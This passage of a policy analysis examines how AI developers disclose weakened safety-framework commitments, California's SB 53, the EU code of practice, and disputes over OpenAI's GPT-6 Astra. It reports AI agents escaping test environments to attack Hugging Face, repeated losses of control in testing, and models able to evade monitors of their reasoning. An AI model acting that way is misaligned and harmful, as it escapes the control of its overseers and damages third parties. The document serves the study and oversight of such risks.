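The rates also leave out edits that developers made without changing the document's version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced this way, mostly with trivial differences. But in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from its description of the models its framework covered, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

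The percentages depend on how finely a document is divided. If a company rewrites a section and announces the rewrite in one vague sentence, splitting the section into ten commitments produces ten partially announced changes instead of perhaps one. Zhu also counted whole sections, treating a section as announced if any change in it was announced. The strict rate was then 49% and the lenient rate 20%.

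### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve pairs, developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, or 75%. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Counting every addition as a strengthening would lower the share to 48%. Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57 commitments and weakened 11. The count also gives a promise to withhold a dangerous model the same weight as a promise to hold a meeting.

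Developers reported weakenings less clearly than strengthenings, which bears more directly on the claim that they play down weakened commitments. On the strict measure, readers could not identify 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) from the developers' accounts, compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). If direction made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That figure assumes the changes are independent, but changes in the same revision share an account and probably its authors. A cruder check compares whole revisions. The share that readers could not identify was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight, and eight coin tosses would give seven or more heads about 3.5% of the time. Some of these comparisons rest on very few changes, since OpenAI strengthened only two commitments.

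Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had the lowest strict rate of the eight revisions, at 48%. The company added and announced "tracked" capability levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. Readers of the company's account of the changes could identify eight of the ten strengthenings Zhu found, but none of the six weakenings.

The gap nearly disappears on the lenient measure. Developers entirely left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. But they more often mentioned the subject of a change without disclosing its direction when the change was a weakening (37%) than when it was a strengthening (22%). In this respect they resembled Boeing, which named MCAS and described it as an addition to speed trim.

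### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

Google DeepMind's framework is based on critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before launching a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, an assessable argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level.

One of these levels concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, a model reached this level if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, published that September, requires that the model "has been used" in this way and that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

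Suppose a model doubles the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. Under the old wording, an outsider could have cited the figure to argue that the model had reached the level. Under the new wording, the company could reply that a doubling is not substantial, or that the faster progress of 2025 is now part of the historical rate. Removing the word "can" may matter even more, because the old definition covered a model that could double the pace of research even if nobody had yet used it to do so, and the new one does not.

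The new baseline and the missing "can" would be material changes even if the figure had stayed. The figure was arguably only an example, since it followed "e.g.", and Zhu's own rules treat lists introduced by "e.g." as illustrative.

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. They wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions of critical capability levels to identify the threats that call for the strictest measures. A reader would learn that the definitions had changed and would probably guess that they had become more precise. Zhu coded the change as partially announced, so it is one of the 134. They also announced that safety reviews for advanced AI research capabilities would now cover large internal deployments as well as public launches, but did not mention that Google DeepMind had loosened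 the definition of a level that triggers these reviews.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also lets the company take competitors' behaviour into account. According to the framework, the extra risk from releasing its own model "is likely low" if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This provision wasn't in version 2.0, and the announcement doesn't mention it. OpenAI had made a similar change five months earlier and listed it in its changelog. The change allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

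### Blind spots and display

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organizations. The first is structural secrecy, which Diane Vaughan used to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialized organization, people see only their own part of the work, and nobody sees the whole. The people who write a changelog would describe the themes they had in mind and miss many of the individual commitments that changed. They should miss commitments that were strengthened about as often as commitments that were weakened.

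The second explanation is decoupling, in which an organization displays a structure that outsiders approve of but behaves differently. Such an organization would describe what it adds to its framework and say less about what it loosens. Zhu thinks structural secrecy fits the large number of vague announcements, and decoupling fits the difference in how weakenings and strengthenings are reported. Zhu does not infer intent, because changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts.

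Deletions explain little of the gap. Someone who writes a changelog from the new version could easily overlook text that is no longer there, and readers could not identify 74% of removals. But they also could not identify 68% of the commitments that stayed in the document in a weaker form.

The gap fits the earlier model, in which a developer gains nothing by announcing a weakened commitment. But developers also failed to identify more than half of the changes that strengthened their commitments, which they had good reason to advertise. Brevity or carelessness must therefore also explain much of their failure to identify weakened commitments.

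### Limits of the coding

Zhu, who also designed the rules, was the only person to code the changes by hand. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass, and Zhu checked about a third of the entries individually. Claude models then repeated the coding three times and blindly recoded the 249 disputed entries, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Anthropic's revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes, so a check by other people or by another company's models would be welcome.

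The coders mostly agreed on whether a change was material and on its direction. They agreed less on whether the developer had announced it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two models that coded the sample scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions.

Most of the disagreement was over whether changes were announced or partially announced. That distinction is the least reliable part of the coding, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on it. The gap remained after a large revision of the codes but narrowed, from 75% for weakenings and 50% for strengthenings to 70% and 52%. The lenient rate changed much more, falling from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu moved many changes from silent to partially announced.

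Eight accounts are also too few to show much about what makes a good one. Nobody has made the same count for another industry's standards, so there is no way to tell whether 64% is unusually high.

### Duties in California and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", a term the law does not define, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer that fails to publish faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can pursue.

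The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements reasonably and in good faith. A company that described a looser threshold as stricter might break this rule, but it could defend a word like "sharpened" because the word is vague.

Developers have a new reason to loosen their frameworks, because the attorney general can now also seek a penalty if they break their own commitments. There is no sign yet that this has made weakening more common. Zhu found that weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before the law took effect and 72% afterwards. The requirement to justify changes does not seem to have improved reporting, since the strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. There are too few revisions to judge the law's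 effect.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers of the most advanced models can sign a voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though they may also show it in other ways. Signatories to the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) promise to include a changelog with every update to their framework, "describing how and why" they changed it. They must give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, unredacted access within five business days of approving the update. They have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office could therefore calculate a silent revision rate for every signatory, but outsiders might not have the texts to do so.

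Google DeepMind's sentence about sharpening its definitions might satisfy both sets of rules, because it gives a reason for the change and describes very generally how the framework changed.

### Listing every change

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment, and whether the commitment became stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. The 2020 aircraft law contains a similar idea, a single document listing the new systems and intended changes in an amended design. For the "2x" change, Google DeepMind might have written one line that a reader could check in a minute: "AI research level 1: removed the example of 2x, the 2020–2024 baseline and the word 'can'. Weakened."

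Developers could also publish a redline, a marked-up text showing every insertion and deletion. Anthropic has done so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions, from April 2026, and found 61 commitments and five material changes. The redline marked all five changes, while Anthropic's changelog and version history identified only three.

Even for this small revision, readers of the redline had to work out the effect of some changes themselves. The redline marked 15 passages, six of them purely editorial. For two of the material changes, Anthropic never stated whether it had strengthened or weakened the commitment. One concerned which internal models its risk reports must cover, and the other concerned how it uses internal feedback on those reports.

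Anthropic did not publish a redline for the largest revision of its safety framework, version 3.0 in February 2026, which made 86 material changes. In an account of more than 14,000 words, it openly explained why it was giving up some promises to act regardless of what competitors did. Readers could still identify only 28 of the 86 changes from that account. Anthropic did not mention, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A redline would have shown that deletion, though it might have been hard to find in such a thorough rewrite.

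The evidence that ordinary itemised changelogs help is weak. Developers that listed more items tended to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58. This is not significant by the usual test, which requires a correlation of about 0.74 in either direction for a sample of only eight revisions. The correlation shrank to −0.13 when Zhu divided the number of items by the number of material changes. These figures are a poor guide to how well Zhu's proposed list would work, because it would be much more detailed than the changelogs in the sample.

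Redlines also cannot show that a commitment has moved to another document, because each covers only one. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance framework, and a redline of the original document would have shown this as a deletion. Anthropic also publishes a changelog for the compliance framework, but it has withdrawn the first three versions, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them. A duty to list changes would therefore work better if developers also had to keep old versions online.

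Developers would still decide which changes were material, and could describe a weakening as a clarification. California could limit this by defining "material modification", perhaps with Zhu's six criteria. The duty might also make developers more reluctant to publish specific commitments, since they would have to list each one they later loosened.

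## California's SB 53 and the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

SB 53 makes a developer's safety framework legally binding and requires a public report with each new frontier model. In the incentive model described earlier, *t* is the cost of announcing a change. Boeing expected that cost to be large and described MCAS in a way meant to reduce it, whereas AI developers in the US faced almost no such cost before 2026. If incentives explain the contrast between the two industries, a law like SB 53 should give developers a reason to describe some of their models as less new, or less dangerous, than they otherwise would.

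### What a developer must publish at release

SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to outsiders. The report gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Most of this information would appear on a product page anyway.

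Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risk under their own framework, what they found, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow the framework. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

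A company can put all of this in a system card, which the large developers already published, so the writing itself adds little to *t*. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain what kind of information they removed and why.

SB 53 requires a release report only when a company makes a model available to third parties, and giving it to someone mainly for development or testing doesn't count. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months. The models behind the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 were experimental versions in OpenAI's own test environment, so OpenAI did not have to publish a release report on them.

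### Who decides whether an update is substantial

A developer must also issue a report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The law doesn't define the phrase. A large developer must instead describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report, so the company writes its own test. Under the aircraft rules, the FAA at least makes the final decision on whether a feature is novel.

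OpenAI's framework under SB 53 contains no explicit test of this kind, although the subject is one of ten that the law lists for every large developer's framework. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have materially changed, and that these can help it decide whether a report needs updating. A customer could not use that passage to predict which updates will come with a report.

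The threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations leaves less to the developer's judgement, because the total includes the original training and any computing the developer has added since. If a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and later retrains it slightly with another 10²², the result is still a frontier model. The small size of the update doesn't change that classification, though the company can still argue that the modification was not substantial.

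Many behaviour changes would go unreported even if every developer interpreted the phrase strictly. Suppose a developer retrains a frontier model, accidentally makes it flatter people as ChatGPT did in 2025, and publishes a report. The report must summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, but it could omit the flattery, which is not a catastrophic risk. Adding a line to a system prompt, like the one that made Claude Code slightly worse, arguably does not modify the model at all.

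By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover the term "substantially modified".

### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its framework for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. The document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU's code of practice. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI defines tiers from 1 to 3 for each risk except manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory.

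On 14 September, eleven days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and then Astra, without assigning any of them a tier in any category. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said companies could choose whatever rules they liked, but once they set them, "you have to follow through with it."

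OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had described the two frameworks in much the same way when it published the newer one, before the dispute.

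The text partly supports each side. OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that its loss-of-control tiers are exploratory except for risks from AI improving itself. It also never expressly promised to publish a model's tier. But it wrote that when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", and that it documents its assessment results in the reports SB 53 requires.

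If OpenAI reviewed a loss-of-control tier for Astra, SB 53 appears to require a summary of the result. If it did not, it appears to have departed from its framework, unless it judged the tiers impracticable, in which case it could have said so briefly.

Readers would have learned little from a cyberattack tier for Astra, because OpenAI had already publicly rated the model "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. The new framework's Tier 3 is for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, which is much the same ability that "Critical" describes.

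Loss of control is different because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. A Tier 2 model can do roughly what a human expert can on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI wrote in its safety summary for Astra that such models could evade monitors of their reasoning "under adversarial conditions". Whether that meets the Tier 2 definition depends largely on what counts as "reliably". OpenAI published plenty of evidence on the question but assigned no tier, so readers have to judge for themselves.

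The pattern of omissions makes deliberate concealment less likely. A company trying to hide one embarrassing tier would probably have published the others, but OpenAI left out even the cyber tier, although it had already announced the equivalent rating. It seems more likely that OpenAI kept writing system cards in the old format and treated the new framework as a document for lawyers. Still, a poor loss-of-control rating would have had a negative *b*, because few customers want a model that its maker may be unable to control, whereas a model that is dangerously good at hacking at least sounds powerful.

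### What breaking the law costs

The fine is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with less revenue must also publish a report but does not face this fine if it fails to do so. A company with annual revenue just above the $500 million threshold for large developers takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. If a court agreed with the Midas Project on three violations and imposed the maximum for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million.

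Suppose, using invented figures, that a proper assessment of loss of control would delay a model by a week, costing its developer $20 million. Even if the developer were certain to receive the maximum fine for one violation, it would save $19 million by skipping the assessment. The fine would not deter it, though bad publicity or the prospect of an investigation might.

SB 53's more burdensome requirement is that developers comply with their own frameworks. If a developer has promised stronger safeguards for models above some threshold, a model that crosses it may need months of extra work. The developer can avoid this work by weakening the promise, but it would have to publish and justify the change. It can also argue that the model has not crossed the threshold, or that critics have misread the promise. Either argument lets it keep advertising the model as its best yet.

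OpenAI now publicly supports SB 53. In August 2026 it asked California to add rules to the law, and said its support was meant to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", according to Fortune (2026). A company may sincerely want such rules and also be more willing to accept their burden if its competitors have to bear it too.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, not the missing tiers. His office had opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

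The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its internal policies.

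Those last two accusations sound like breaches of SB 53, but the laws named at the head of the complaint are older ones on unfair competition and public nuisance. That choice doesn't entirely rule out SB 53, because a California unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another law. It also doesn't suggest that the state has endorsed the Midas Project's argument about tiers. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

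Part of the case is about disclosure to the state itself. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigations and answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested the state's account.

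SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but it may not have required reports of all 80 incidents. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and property damage counts only when it results from a catastrophic risk. An incident also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of the 80 incidents may fit that description, but a case in which an agent only left a test environment and used someone else's server probably would not.

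### Models described as not advanced enough

OpenAI had released a model without a full report before SB 53 existed. In April 2025 it launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. It advertised the model as a major improvement on GPT-4o at coding and following instructions. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI later added that the model was no more intelligent than o3, which it had released around the same time with a system card.

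If a more capable model has passed tests for dangerous abilities, it is sensible to argue that a weaker one is unlikely to fail them. This argument is much less persuasive for the rest of a system card, because a less capable model can still be more sycophantic or easier to talk out of its safety rules.

SB 53 defines a frontier model by computing power, so a developer could no longer avoid a report by calling a model "not frontier". A new model above the threshold needs a report however it compares with the company's best, while a model below it is exempt even if it is unusually dangerous for its size. Outsiders often can't check whether a model is above the threshold, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used.

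The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was the first sign of how companies might argue once their frameworks had legal force. OpenAI published a system card for the model and treated it as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

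OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the report released with the model. Critics quoted by Fortune did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

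The old promise may have been badly drafted, and clarifying it in public is better than ignoring it. But OpenAI published the clarification in the same document that covered the model it exempted. If OpenAI had amended the framework some months earlier, readers could have judged the change before anything depended on it.

With GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, as with MCAS, the company's classification of a product reduced what it had to do. GPT-4.1 is the closer match in form, because OpenAI used two or three words in place of a system card, but the motive is harder to match. No law required a system card in April 2025, so OpenAI was saving itself some work and perhaps some criticism, whereas Boeing was trying to avoid a simulator requirement worth hundreds of millions of dollars. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the avoided cost could have been substantial, but OpenAI's argument was about how autonomous the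 model was and did not depend on presenting the model as old.

OpenAI also made both arguments in public, where critics could answer them within days. Boeing's staff agreed on their description in a meeting, and the minutes, which also record their reason, came out only after two crashes. No similar record of OpenAI's reasons has emerged for either model, so one can say only that the classifications were convenient.

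### Modified models in the EU

The EU's AI Act, like SB 53, raises the question of when a changed model should bring new duties. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 set a numerical test for companies that modify somebody else's general-purpose model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, it uses a third of the threshold for the relevant class of model. For the most advanced models, those presumed to pose systemic risk, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, so a third of it is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

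An invented example shows how high this is. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) for every token, or fragment of text, that it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens therefore uses

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

A third of that is 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Another company now retrains the model on 100,000 warm, admiring conversations of 500 tokens each, a total of 50 million tokens. This takes 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/270,000 of the threshold. The company would have to train on more than 13 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, but 50 million could easily be enough to make a candid assistant flatter its users.

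The table applies both laws to this model. The EU column assumes that another company makes the change, while the SB 53 column assumes that the original developer does.

| Change | Operations used in training | New provider under the EU threshold? | Release report under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line in the system prompt asking for more encouragement | None | No | Probably not |
| A stricter safety filter around the model | None | No | Probably not |
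| Retraining on 100,000 admiring conversations | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | No | Depends on the developer's own test |
| Further training on 16 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Almost certainly |

Computing power, which a company can calculate before it starts, is a reasonable guide to how much more a model can do but a poor guide to how differently it will behave. The Commission presented the figure as an indication and expected few modifications to reach it at first. A lower threshold would still miss the cases in the first two rows, and one low enough to cover the third would also cover thousands of harmless adaptations by small firms.

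The Commission treats a model that its original provider trains further as the same model, so OpenAI would not become the provider of a new model by retraining its own. OpenAI does have to keep the existing documentation current. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it will update its report on a model covered by the AI Act if it has reason to believe the grounds for accepting the model's risks have been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses that increase risk, and a serious incident.

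OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. Developers that replace their best model every few months could often use the exception for upcoming releases.

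The EU approach is better than California's at catching dangers that build up after release, because a serious incident can prompt an update even if the developer has changed nothing. Like SB 53, though, it focuses on severe risks. A chatbot that became more flattering would need an updated report only if the developer saw this as something like large-scale harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as the "strategic distortion of human behavior".

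### Trusting developers and checking their claims

The best case for California's approach is that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and requires them to publish evidence that others can use to write better laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds signs of a consensus around publishing and implementing safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation.

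The Astra dispute offers some support for this view. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation against OpenAI only because the law required the company to publish its framework and follow it. The small nonprofit read two sets of public documents, noticed that they didn't match, and got an answer from OpenAI. This kind of oversight takes few resources, but it works only when public documents can reveal a broken promise.

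Critics doubt that SB 53 verifies much. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required audits, set up a regulatory board and forbidden some deployments, but the governor vetoed it.

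That prediction has held up fairly well. A watchdog and a magazine pointed out the missing tiers, and the state began investigating OpenAI's agents after an attack on another company became public. SB 53 does protect employees who report dangers to the authorities, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Those employees could know whether OpenAI ever gave Astra a loss-of-control tier. An engineer outside that group who knew would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

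Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 needs strengthening, and name three areas. California needs more capacity to evaluate models, or it cannot tell whether a developer's assessment is any good. The government also needs enough information about serious incidents, which the argument over OpenAI's subpoenas bears out. (Some of the report's contributors and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they now have a stake in how the law develops.)

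The remaining area is recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. A law that requires a public report at release suits this area badly, because the developer might never release its most consequential model. If a company spent a year using such a model to build its successor, the Office of Emergency Services would receive perhaps four confidential summaries written by the company, and the public would get no release report until the company offered either model to outsiders.
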